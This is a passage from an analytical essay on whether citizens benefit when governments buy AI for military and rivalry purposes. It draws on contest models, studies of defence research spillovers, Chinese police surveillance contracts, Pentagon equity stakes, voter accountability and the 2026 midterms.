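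Much of Drexler's case depends on defences that don't exist yet. He also admits that the value some people place on power over others "remains problematic", and that his payoffs may understate "the joys of crushing an adversary". This is a serious limit when the subject is national power, because two states can both become a thousand times richer but can't both move ahead of each other. In the contest model, where each extra unit is worth as much as the last, a larger prize leads to more spending. Drexler's argument therefore works better for governments that want power for the sake of their citizens' prosperity than for those that want to be first.

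### What the contest leaves out

The model has one round, but real rivalries last for years, and Jervis notes that repetition can make cooperation rational even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose, using the figures in the table, that two states agree to spend 5 each. One that cheats gains about 13 in the first year, then loses 20 every year after that if the rival responds by permanently spending 25. Most governments would keep such an agreement if they could detect cheating. But if one year's lead in AI could settle the contest permanently, the rival might have no chance to punish the cheat.

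The example also assumes that nothing the two sides do can destroy the prize. The article in TIME compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person's sprint could drown everyone. If the race with *r* = 1 carried a 10% chance of destroying the whole prize, each public's expected net gain would fall from 25 to 20. Neither government would count the danger it imposed on the other country.

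Real states are also unequal, and they have allies and more than one rival. Some of what they buy has civilian uses that may repay part of its cost, but the model counts all of the spending as lost. The model also treats a state's citizens as a single person who bears all the burdens and receives all the gains. If an intelligence office's ranking software wrongly picks someone out, that person suffers harm that appears in no budget, and may get no more protection from foreign spies than anyone else.

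## Do citizens gain when governments buy AI for rivalry?

Some of the money that states spend on rivalry benefits their citizens. The internet grew out of a Pentagon-funded network, and supporters of military and industrial programmes often argue that AI will repay its cost similarly, through new products, jobs and growth. A famous success can't show how much a typical programme returns, because people forget the programmes that returned nothing.

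The return on a purchase must also be compared with what the same money and people would have produced in their best other use. Citizens gain if the security they get and the civilian benefits are together worth more than that. Suppose $100 million of military AI research brings $60 million in civilian benefits, while the same effort in medicine would have brought $150 million. The military research is then worth doing only if it adds security worth more than $90 million. If a rival matches the programme, the added security may be worth close to nothing.

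### Defence research and private research

Economists disagree about whether public research money adds to private research or replaces it. They call it crowding out when a government pays for work that a firm would have done anyway, or hires the scientists whom firms need. They call it crowding in when public research produces knowledge and equipment that make further private research more worthwhile. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tests which effect is larger, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France.

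Simply comparing industries that receive more government money with those that receive less would mislead, because governments may choose industries that are already growing or prop up ones in trouble. Moretti and colleagues therefore used defence research spending, which rises and falls largely because of war and politics. Many OECD countries increased it sharply after 2001, for example. The researchers predicted how much each industry would receive from changes in the national total, and estimated the effect using only that predicted amount, which the industry's own prospects should have little influence on.

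They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research on average, and that the extra private research raised productivity.

How much private money this brings in depends on who already pays for most of the research. If firms in an industry spend $40 million and the government spends $10 million, a 10% public increase costs $1 million and a 5% private increase brings in $2 million. If the amounts are reversed, the public increase costs $4 million and brings in $500,000. Firms pay for most research in the United States, so the American return looks good. The technology think tank ITIF (2019) used a lower estimate of 4.3%, from an early draft, and still concluded that the $70 billion the US government put into defence research in 2004 led firms to spend about as much again.

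This is decent evidence against the view that military research just displaces private research. It doesn't show that military research is the best way to encourage private research, because the estimate compares more public money in an industry with less, not with the same money spent on disease research or left with taxpayers. Research spending is also a cost. If scientists are scarce, some of the increase may go into higher salaries for the same work, although the productivity result suggests that not all of it does. Much of what the Pentagon now buys from AI companies isn't research, either. For example, a chatbot that helps 2 million staff with paperwork may save time without producing new knowledge.

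Moretti and colleagues also found that public research money in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. This spillover benefits people in general, but it works against a government that wants to gain relative to other countries. Secrecy and export controls, the usual ways to limit the spillover, can also reduce the benefit at home. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer until the department lifted the order on 30 June, which left American users without them for over two weeks.

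Rivalry can also cancel out the civilian return. If both governments in the earlier contest model, with *r* = 1, expected to get back 40% of their spending, each would spend about 42 instead of 25, and its citizens would still net 25.

### Chinese firms with police contracts

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied AI purchases directly in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They examined whether companies that got more data from Chinese police went on to make more commercial software. Police forces in China hire companies to run facial recognition on street video, and the companies can use that video to train algorithms that they can then adapt for shops. One 2018 contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

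The answer could go either way. Write *d* for the government data a firm receives, *p* for its private data, *s* for other things it can use in both kinds of work, such as data-management tools, and *n* for staff and equipment that can serve only one customer at a time. The change in commercial software *q* for each extra unit of government data is

Δq/Δd = F_d + F_p · Δp/Δd + F_s · Δs/Δd + F_n · Δn/Δd

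where each *F* is the extra commercial software that one more unit of that input produces. *F_d* is the direct benefit of the data. Better tools add to it. The other two terms will often be negative, because the firm may collect less data of its own and may move engineers from commercial products to police work.

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one contract. They counted each firm's new products in the government's software register and trained a language-processing model to sort the products by intended customer. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

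Any police contract can bring a firm money, prestige and useful contacts. To separate the effect of the data from these benefits, the study compared how much firms' output rose after a data-rich first police contract with how much it rose after a data-scarce one. The increase was larger after data-rich contracts, by an estimated two or so commercial products over three years. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, so police work did not, on balance, displace their commercial work.

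The two groups had not been diverging before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the data-rich firms were simply better. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman also tested whether capital, reputation, market access or ties to local government could explain the result, and concluded that these could not. In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, the economist Bombardini (2021) credited their paper and a companion study with being the first to show important spillovers from government AI purchases to commercial AI. The weakest part of the study is its sorting of products by customer, which had a median accuracy of 72%, though the researchers left products with an unclear customer out of the commercial count.

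The study measures the effect of having more police data rather than less, among firms that all had police contracts. It can't show whether China's economy gained from police purchases as a whole. If a data-rich firm grew by hiring engineers from a company that makes medical scanners, the count would include the firm's new products but not the loss of scanners those engineers would have built. Product counts are also a poor measure of value to the public. The study's example of a commercial use is software that follows shoppers around a store and predicts what they will buy, which some shoppers would pay to avoid. The people in the street video also gave up some privacy, and may lose more if the cameras help the police suppress protest.

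In a 2021 version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues modelled some of these costs across the wider economy. In their model, a surveillance state's demand for AI may incidentally raise growth, but it can also distort innovation, divert resources from other uses and infringe civil liberties. They concluded that giving firms government data may be justified when citizens have limited privacy concerns and the data are very useful across products. Privacy concerns are hard to measure in a country where complaining about the police is risky.

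The Chinese result probably doesn't carry over well to the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The Chinese firms needed data that only the state had, whereas the leading American companies built their models for commercial customers first and then sold them to the government. Classified data are also harder to reuse in commercial products, even indirectly through a trained model.

### What the state takes from other uses

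The July 2025 contracts are small next to the companies' other business. Anthropic's had a ceiling of $200 million, and by May 2026 the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even paid in full in a single year, the contract would have come to about 0.4% of that revenue. A customer of this size can't do much to speed up the company's research or pull its effort away from commercial work.

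Wider programmes could have a larger effect, mainly by drawing engineers away from other work. An engineer who spends a year on targeting software can't spend it on software that reads X-rays, and training more such engineers takes years. When the state suddenly wants more of them, it mostly moves them from other employers and raises their pay. For the same reason, job counts are a poor measure of benefit. A contractor that hires 500 AI engineers can truthfully report 500 jobs, though nearly all those engineers would have had good jobs anyway. A magnet factory in a town with high unemployment is more likely to hire people who would otherwise be out of work.

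State demand also affects what researchers learn to do. According to its official summary, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 includes more than $1 billion extra for unmanned vessels and a briefing on using AI to detect biological threats. Work on detecting diseases would help hospitals even if no attack ever came. Unmanned vessels have civilian uses too, such as surveying the seabed, but a navy will ask for features that surveyors don't need.

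Chips and electricity raise a different problem, because governments and companies compete for the same supply. In the short run, factories and power stations can't produce much more, so an extra government order pushes up the price until another buyer, perhaps a hospital or a university, drops out. Over several years, steady government orders might encourage suppliers to expand and so make chips cheaper.

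It is very hard to say how much of the current price of chips or electricity comes from government demand. The Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI-related investments covers too many things to show how much would go to chips. The Senate bill would also have the Pentagon plan for private data centres on military bases, where it may become even harder to separate the government's electricity use from a company's.

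### Industrial competition and the Genesis Mission

Industrial rivalry wastes less than military rivalry because its products are useful in themselves. If the United States and China both develop a cheaper battery, drivers in both countries benefit, whereas better missiles on both sides may cancel out. But part of industrial policy resembles an arms race. If two governments each offer a chip maker $5 billion to build its one new factory on their soil, they will get one factory between them, and the company will keep a subsidy it might not have needed.

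The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI research programme, is mostly useful to citizens. The executive order behind it directs the department to connect its AI agents with automated laboratories, so that the agents can propose experiments, have machines run them, and use the results to choose the next ones. A fusion reactor designed this way would supply power regardless of what China built. But the department also maintains America's nuclear warheads, and it can use the same computers for that work.

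Whether citizens benefit depends largely on who owns the discoveries. The order tells the department to set rules for ownership, licensing and trade secrets when it works with companies. Suppose public data and laboratory time lead to a new battery material, which a partner company patents. Taxpayers have paid for part of the discovery, and may pay again through a high price while the patent lasts. But without a patent, the company might never spend the money to turn the material into a product. A licence with a price limit, or a share of the royalties for the government, would be a compromise.

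The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Published papers and patents would be easy to count, but AI greatly reduces the work of producing them, so a doubling of either might mean very little.

### Who gains and who loses from government shareholdings

The US government also buys parts of companies. The Pentagon has taken a $400 million stake in a rare-earths producer and a $1 billion stake in the rocket-motor business of the defence company L3Harris, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). Neither business makes AI. Rare earths are used in magnets for drone motors and many other machines, and officials want a supply that China can't cut off. Across all agencies, the administration has taken or announced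 stakes in more than 20 companies, according to DeHaven's *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

Taxpayers' risk depends on the form of the support. Suppose the Pentagon puts $100 million into a privately owned company worth $150 million, either as a grant, as a loan with $20 million of interest, or in exchange for 40% of the shares. The company then either fails and becomes worthless, or triples in value from $250 million to $750 million.

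| Form of support | Taxpayers, if it fails | Taxpayers, if it triples | Private owners, if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | −$100 million | −$100 million | +$600 million |
| Loan | −$100 million | +$20 million | +$480 million |
| 40% stake | −$100 million | +$200 million | +$300 million |

This is the best argument for stakes. If the public is going to take the risk anyway, it should share in the success. Lending does have one advantage that the table leaves out. If a company fails, its remaining assets go to lenders before shareholders. A stake also brings in no money until the government sells the shares or collects dividends. If the proceeds go back into a Pentagon investment fund, taxpayers may never notice them.

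DeHaven argues that a good reason to subsidise a mine or factory doesn't justify owning it. The government can use grants, purchase contracts or quicker permits instead. If it owns shares, it has a financial interest in companies that it also regulates and buys from. This tempts it to favour those companies, which is a bad deal for the public. If the Pentagon owns 40% of a supplier and overpays it by $10 million, the Pentagon's shares rise in value by at most $4 million, and the other owners get the remaining $6 million.

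He also worries about who those other owners are. He cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that a White House adviser, Peter Navarro, pushed the Pentagon towards an equity deal with Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker. Donald Trump Jr.'s venture firm had invested in Vulcan before the Pentagon proposed lending the company $620 million. The deal may have been sound, since America needs magnets, but citizens can't easily check that. Agency loss can be hard to detect when a policy also has a good public reason.

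### The limits proposed for 2027

The Senate committee's version of the 2027 NDAA, the yearly defence policy law, would let the Pentagon buy stakes in companies, within limits. All future stakes would have to go through one lending office, the Office of Strategic Capital. It could invest only in critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, and could put no more than $500 million into any one company. Its money could make up at most 40% of the total equity invested in a company, and the Pentagon could never own more than half of it. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $250 million for the first year, which congressional appropriators would still have to approve.

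The bill's definition of a stake, quoted in Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026), includes warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) and revenue-sharing deals, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limits by calling a stake something else. The L3Harris investment would be twice the permitted size and outside the industries the bill permits. The list of permitted industries also leaves out AI companies and chip makers. The bill's limits on the Pentagon would not cover the government's stake in Intel, which came through the Commerce Department.

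Before each deal, officials would have to certify that the investment is needed and cost-effective, review the company's ownership, and brief the defence committees. They would then have to wait 15 business days, or 30 for investments of $50 million or more. The Pentagon could not hold board seats or votes. That makes political meddling in the company harder, but it leaves taxpayers bearing a large share of the risk with no say if the managers do badly.

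Washington Technology reports that the ownership review would cover conflicts of interest. DeHaven objects that the bill doesn't appear to stop officials, presidential relatives or political allies from profiting. Warren drafted an amendment that would close part of this gap by banning investments in companies where certain senior officials hold a significant interest.

None of these limits was law in early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's bill, mainly over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, took a first step towards passing the NDAA as part of a larger year-end package, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

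### The measurements that would settle it

Economists can already estimate part of *a* by measuring private research, productivity and new products. To complete the estimate, they would need to know how much more those products are worth to users than users pay for them. For each company in which it has taken a stake, the government could publish the price it paid, the stake's present value and any money returned to the Treasury.

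The alternative use, *b*, is harder to observe, but researchers could still study it. They could follow the engineers whom defence programmes hire and see what their former employers stop making. They could also compare military AI research with medical or energy research of the same size, using a design like the one Moretti and colleagues applied to defence. Separate accounts of the chips and electricity that governments buy would show how much public orders raise prices for other buyers.

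The worst gap is in *S*. An estimate would have to include how much a purchase reduces the chance or harm of an attack once rivals have responded, and much of the evidence is secret or concerns wars that didn't happen. The estimate should also count harm to people the systems watch or wrongly select as a loss, and agencies could count at least the wrong selections. Without an estimate of *S*, the public can't tell whether a programme with a poor civilian return is still worth its cost, and has to take the word of the agency that wants to buy it.

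## How far do elections discipline these requests?

Voters can control a government that buys software without understanding the software, because they can judge how things turned out and vote against whoever was responsible. In Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973), an office-holder can either take something for himself now, at the public's expense, or behave well and keep the pay and powers of office for another term. He behaves well if staying in office is worth more to him.

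John Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control*, added that voters can't see how hard an incumbent tried or how difficult conditions were, only how well off they are, so their best plan is to set a standard and re-elect anyone who meets it. If the standard is too high, an incumbent facing a bad year gives up and takes what he can, while one who faces too low a standard makes little effort. Ferejohn also found that voters lose much of their control when each looks only at personal benefits, because the incumbent can then play groups off against each other, so they do better to judge how the whole country has done.

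James Fearon argued in a 1999 chapter on electoral accountability that voters also use elections to pick honest, able people who share their aims. Such people behave well even with no election to fear. This matters for American AI policy because the Constitution bars President Trump from running again. Voters can punish his party but can't threaten him with defeat.

The threat of electoral defeat does little to deter a politician from any single purchase. Suppose keeping office is worth 10 to him, and approving an AI system that the public wouldn't want is worth 1. He will hold back only if the approval raises his chance of losing by more than 10 percentage points. For that to happen, voters must see the harm, trace it to him, and care enough to change the result. If the chances of these three things are 20%, 50% and 10%, the approval adds just 1 point to his risk of defeat. Doubling all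 three chances raises the added risk to 8 points, and he still approves the system.

### Why AI requests seldom cost anyone votes

Much of what a defence ministry buys is meant to prevent attacks, and voters give little credit for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential votes with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 in later damage. Voters would probably give politicians as little credit for backing an AI system that deters an attack.

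Harm can be just as hard to see. The intelligence office's ranking software wrongly flags 9,000 or more people a year, and hardly any of them would find out. Even if all 9,000 knew and changed their votes, they would be spread across the country and make up less than 0.01% of the more than 100 million people who vote in an American midterm. Secrecy also hides most of the other effects.

When something goes wrong in public, everyone in the chain of delegation can blame someone else, and voters can remove only the members of Congress and the President. G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten (1993) compared elections in 19 democracies and found that voters punish governments for a bad economy more reliably where one party is clearly in charge. Responsibility for most AI purchases is much less clear than that.

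Voters also have other priorities. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in the 2026 midterms. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters in October to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Inflation came first with 22%, and foreign policy got 6%. The pollsters sorted the answers into 17 named categories, none of them for AI, and only 2% fell under "other". Some people worried about AI may have said "the economy" or "inflation", but most voters did not think of AI first.

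### Kant's argument that those who pay will hesitate

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant gave the classic reason to expect citizens to restrain their government's wars. Kant argued that if a war needs their consent, they will think hard before giving it, because they would have to fight, pay for the war from their own property, repair the damage and carry the debt. In his view, a ruler who treats the state as his own can go to war for trivial reasons, because he loses none of his banquets, hunts or country houses.

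The argument works only if the people who decide also bear the consequences. Kant saw some of the ways states could avoid this constraint. He wanted them to stop borrowing for foreign quarrels, because easy credit makes war easy to start. He also wanted them to eventually abolish standing armies, partly because he thought hiring men to kill or be killed treated them as machines.

History supports Kant only in part. Democracies have rarely fought each other, but they have fought many wars against other kinds of state, and citizens bear the burden of those wars too. Sebastian Rosato objects in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003) that most citizens of a modern democracy bear very little of the burden of a typical war. Most of it falls on soldiers and their families, who are a small minority.

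### Replacing soldiers with equipment

Jonathan Caverley argues in *Democratic Militarism* (2014) that military equipment changes how much of a war's burden falls on the median voter, the person in the middle when voters are lined up by income. For example, a small war might bring each citizen a benefit worth 8 and impose an average burden of 10. If everyone shares the danger equally, the median voter loses 2 and opposes the war. But if machines do the fighting and a proportional income tax pays for them, a median voter with 70% of the average income pays only 7, gains 1 and supports the war, although the country still loses 2 per head. In a more unequal country, the median income is further below the average, so the median voter has more to gain from such a war.

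Caverley argues that a democracy can start an unwise war because its leaders listened to voters. He supports this with statistics on public opinion and states' use of force, and with histories of the late Victorian empire, Vietnam and Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. He argues that the Johnson administration relied on firepower in Vietnam, even though it was poorly suited to fighting guerrillas, because sending many more infantry to protect villages would have burdened the average voter more.

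In *Who Lost Vietnam?* (2010), James McAllister argued that the documents don't support Caverley's account of Vietnam. He held that General William Westmoreland and other soldiers were more responsible for the strategy than civilians worried about voters were. The theory also assumes that weapons burden poorer voters mainly through taxes. They may burden them in other ways, for example if the government cuts a health programme to buy drones.

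Autonomous weapons fit Caverley's argument closely, since they are equipment that does a soldier's job. But much of the AI the Pentagon buys today mainly saves time for people who already worked at some distance from the fighting. His theory therefore applies better to the swarms of armed drones now in development than to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal.

### Wars without a tax bill

In *Taxing Wars* (2018), Sarah Kreps argues that a special war tax makes citizens ask what the war is for and when it will end, while borrowing lets leaders avoid those questions. American governments raised taxes sharply for both world wars and for Korea, and Congress passed an income tax surcharge in 1968 to help pay for Vietnam. The government borrowed to pay for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and cut taxes as well.

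She tested part of this with Gustavo Flores-Macías in *Borrowing Support for War* (2017). They ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain in which people read about a possible military operation, and some also read that a new tax would pay for it. Support was about 10 points lower among those who read about the tax.

A survey experiment measures a first reaction to an imaginary war, so the effect in a real one could be larger or smaller. The history is also hard to interpret, because leaders may borrow when a war is already unpopular and a tax would leave it without enough support to continue. Barro raised another objection in a 1974 paper on government debt. If people understand that borrowing now means taxes later, they should treat the two alike, though the 10-point gap suggests that many do not.

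Governments rarely raise a separate tax to buy AI. The Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI-related investments in 2027 comes to about $170 for each person in the United States, but people won't be billed for it separately. Governments also buy the systems years before they use them. By the time a leader considers a war, voters may have paid for the drones long ago, so the only drone cost left to weigh against fighting is the cost of replacing them.

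### Casualties and the places that bear them

In *The Casualty Gap* (2010), Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen matched census data with the home towns of American soldiers killed in wars from the Second World War to Iraq. Rich and poor communities lost soldiers at similar rates in the Second World War, but from Korea onwards, communities with lower incomes and less education lost more.

These losses affected votes. In an earlier study of the 2006 Senate elections, Kriner and Shen found that Republican candidates did worse in places that had lost more soldiers in Iraq. In later survey experiments, they told some people about the gap in losses between rich and poor communities, and those people became less willing to accept casualties. Most Americans don't know about the gap, so the wars seem fairer to them than they are.

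The communities with the most deaths differ from others in ways that could also have affected their votes, though the researchers tried to allow for this. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler (2006) think casualties matter less than the prospect of winning. In *Success Matters*, they used polls on Iraq to argue that Americans will tolerate many deaths if they expect the war to succeed.

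If AI replaces soldiers, it could close the casualty gap by preventing the deaths, which would be a very large gain for soldiers' families. But those families are also the voters with the strongest reason to ask whether a war is worthwhile, and they would lose that reason. The net effect depends on how often the state then fights. If AI halves the number of soldiers killed in each war but the government fights three times as many wars, total military deaths rise by half. The extra wars would also harm foreign civilians, who cannot vote in that state's elections.

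A country whose soldiers stay at home can still suffer in a war, because an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at may attack its cities, shipping or power grids instead. Voters would then have to repair the damage, which Kant listed among the burdens of war, and this burden might fall more evenly across the population than military deaths do now.

### What people tell pollsters about military AI

People usually say they dislike weapons that choose their own targets. In December 2020, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It found that 61% opposed the use of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, while 21% supported it. In the United States, 55% were opposed.

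Public opposition to autonomous weapons can weaken when people learn why a government might want them. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments on Americans. Participants became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Defence ministries normally give these two reasons, so a poll that omits them probably overstates the resistance a government would face.

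The main findings of recent polls are about AI more generally. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat. That worry is close to the problem of the requester, but the people Americans had in mind could be criminals, foreign governments or their own government.

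*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The Pentagon could keep AI under human control and still do things that many of those people would hate. The intelligence office's ranking software is always under human control, and so is a drone that fires only when an officer orders it to.

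Public support for domestic surveillance probably depends even more on how the question is worded. A pollster could describe the same program as using AI to find foreign spies or as letting the military search Americans' location data without a warrant, and most people would probably like the first description much better. A fair question would mention how many innocent people the software flags for each spy, but the public doesn't have that number for any real system.

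### The midterms of November 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in an election where AI was a prominent issue. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, reports that they won 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44. It says that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses from AI, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but it does not list weapons or spying among the campaign issues.

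Data centres had the clearest effect. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spend money on AI politics, reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures about them went against the industry. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans also had hard-line positions against data centres in their platforms, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and state races.

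Observers disagree about how many votes opposition to data centres changed. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue for them. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks this opposition helped shape important races. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

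The wording of the questions explains some of this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. People can call many things a major factor when a pollster reads them out. Half of registered voters called health care "extremely important" in a poll reported in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026), but only 2% named it when The Economist/YouGov asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Hashim is probably right about the national result, though worries about electricity bills must have added something to the general anger about prices.

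Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed having a data centre in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates. A vote for a candidate covers dozens of issues, so a strong opinion on one of them may not change how someone votes. The ballot measures let people vote on data centres separately. Residents could see the site or the plans, knew which council had to decide, and had a yes-or-no question to answer. No American voter has had a ballot question like this about targeting software or the analysis of commercial data.

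The war with Iran drew voters' attention to military matters. In a Gallup poll, only the economy and health care ranked above it among voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an AP-NORC survey, roughly 7 in 10 registered voters wanted ending the war to be among Congress's top priorities (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). This partly supports Kant, since the public wanted to stop a war that its government was fighting with a great deal of advanced equipment. But people who want a war to end may have no opinion on the AI that the armed forces use in it, so the next government could end the war and still order more of the same software.

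The election may still affect military AI in ways few voters intended. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans on data centres could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. Military AI also needs computing power, so residents who voted over noise and electricity bills may slow it. However, the Pentagon would get priority for some of the remaining capacity, and a town's ban may not apply to a data centre on a military base.

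Congress could have a more direct effect. From 3 January 2027 the Democrats will control its committees and can demand documents and testimony. WilmerHale expects them to ask how the Pentagon uses AI in military planning, what limits apply, and whether its relationships with AI companies have influenced what it buys. If they do, votes cast over electricity prices will have helped bring the Pentagon's AI contracts under review by a hostile committee.

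Congress may not make investigating the Pentagon's AI contracts a priority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers have said about the technology investigations they plan. Its tracker has ten subject categories, including data centres, Nvidia's chips and surveillance by the immigration authorities, but none for military or intelligence AI. Only about 4 in 10 voters in the AP-NORC survey wanted investigations of the Trump administration to be a high priority. Members who pursue the Pentagon's contracts will therefore need a motive other than voter demand, such as embarrassing the President or a personal interest in the subject.

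Corruption is the most likely link between voters' concerns and these purchases. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI touched on issues that did decide votes, including corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. Voters don't need technical knowledge to object when a president's relatives profit from a defence deal. Elections are better at punishing this kind of agency loss than at correcting a badly chosen measure of success in a surveillance contract.

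### When voters want to win

Even if elections were strong enough to make officials follow the public's wishes, the public might want to beat other countries. In the earlier contest model, hawkish officials could leave both publics with nothing. Perfectly faithful officials can do the same if voters enjoy being ahead.

Suppose a public gains 50 units of satisfaction if its state takes the whole prize of 100 and loses 50 if its rival does, with satisfaction changing linearly in between, so that an equal split brings none. Each extra share of the prize is then worth twice as much to voters, so with *r* = 1 each government spends 50 instead of 25. The two states still split the prize equally, so neither public gets any satisfaction. Each receives 50, pays 50 and nets nothing. Replacing the officials can't help, because they did what voters wanted and the entire loss comes from the rivalry between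 the states.

In 1909, during Britain's naval race with Germany, the Admiralty asked for six new battleships and ministers who wanted to save money offered four. The Conservative opposition campaigned with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", newspapers took it up, and the government eventually ordered eight. Germany then built its ships more slowly than the Admiralty had feared.

Candidates can also compete by exaggerating a threat. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights that he didn't want to reveal. By late 1961, satellite pictures had shown that the United States was well ahead. A candidate's warning of an "AI gap" with China would be even harder to refute today, because aerial and satellite pictures can't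 show how many capable AI systems a country has.

Horowitz's experiments suggest that the public would respond to such a warning, but the 2026 results weakly suggest otherwise. Gage reports that the investors behind the main pro-industry campaign network believe, among other things, that regulation helps China. Groups on that side spent $27.9 million, and the network lost the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim. But groups that favour more regulation spent $44.4 million, and most Republicans were having a bad year anyway. Voters who rejected a data centre near their homes may also still want America to lead the world in AI, with the data centres built elsewhere.

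A leader who wants an agreement with a rival that voters fear has to persuade them that the terms are safe, which they usually can't check. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, show why a hawk may find this easier. Voters learn little when a dove proposes a deal, because a dove would propose one in almost any circumstances, but when a hawk proposes one they can infer that he has seen good reasons for it. Voters who reward politicians for being tough on China might therefore accept an AI arms agreement from one of those politicians, if any of them wanted to sign it.

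## How far does control of the budget discipline them?

Unlike an election, a budget lets lawmakers decide on programmes separately. The US Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated by law, so Congress can stop a single AI purchase without removing a president. This power's effect depends on how clearly the budget describes a purchase and how long the Pentagon has to spend the money.

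The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in 2025 to speed up the mass production of drones and other unmanned systems. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Officials had said little about what the group did. One told Task & Purpose that the request covers all of the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so part of the increase may be existing spending under a new heading.

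### From request to appropriation

The armed forces and defence agencies first say what they want. The Pentagon and the White House decide how much of it to request, and the President sends Congress the total, with documents describing each line. For fiscal 2027 the total was $1.45 trillion, 44% more than the year before. The Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion as ordinary yearly appropriations and the other $350 billion as one-time money in a separate law. Congressional Research Service figures show that only $1 billion of the DAWG's request was yearly money. The other $53.6 billion was in the one-time package, along with $29.5 billion for the "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal". At this stage legislators can question officials in hearings but cannot yet vote on the request.

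Authorization comes next, when the House and Senate armed services committees write the NDAA. Both committees recommended the $1 billion for the DAWG. The Senate version would also restrict the group's funds and the Defense Secretary's travel money until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier defence laws required. Such a condition may help legislators more than a small cut would, because officials have to deliver the reports before they can spend freely.

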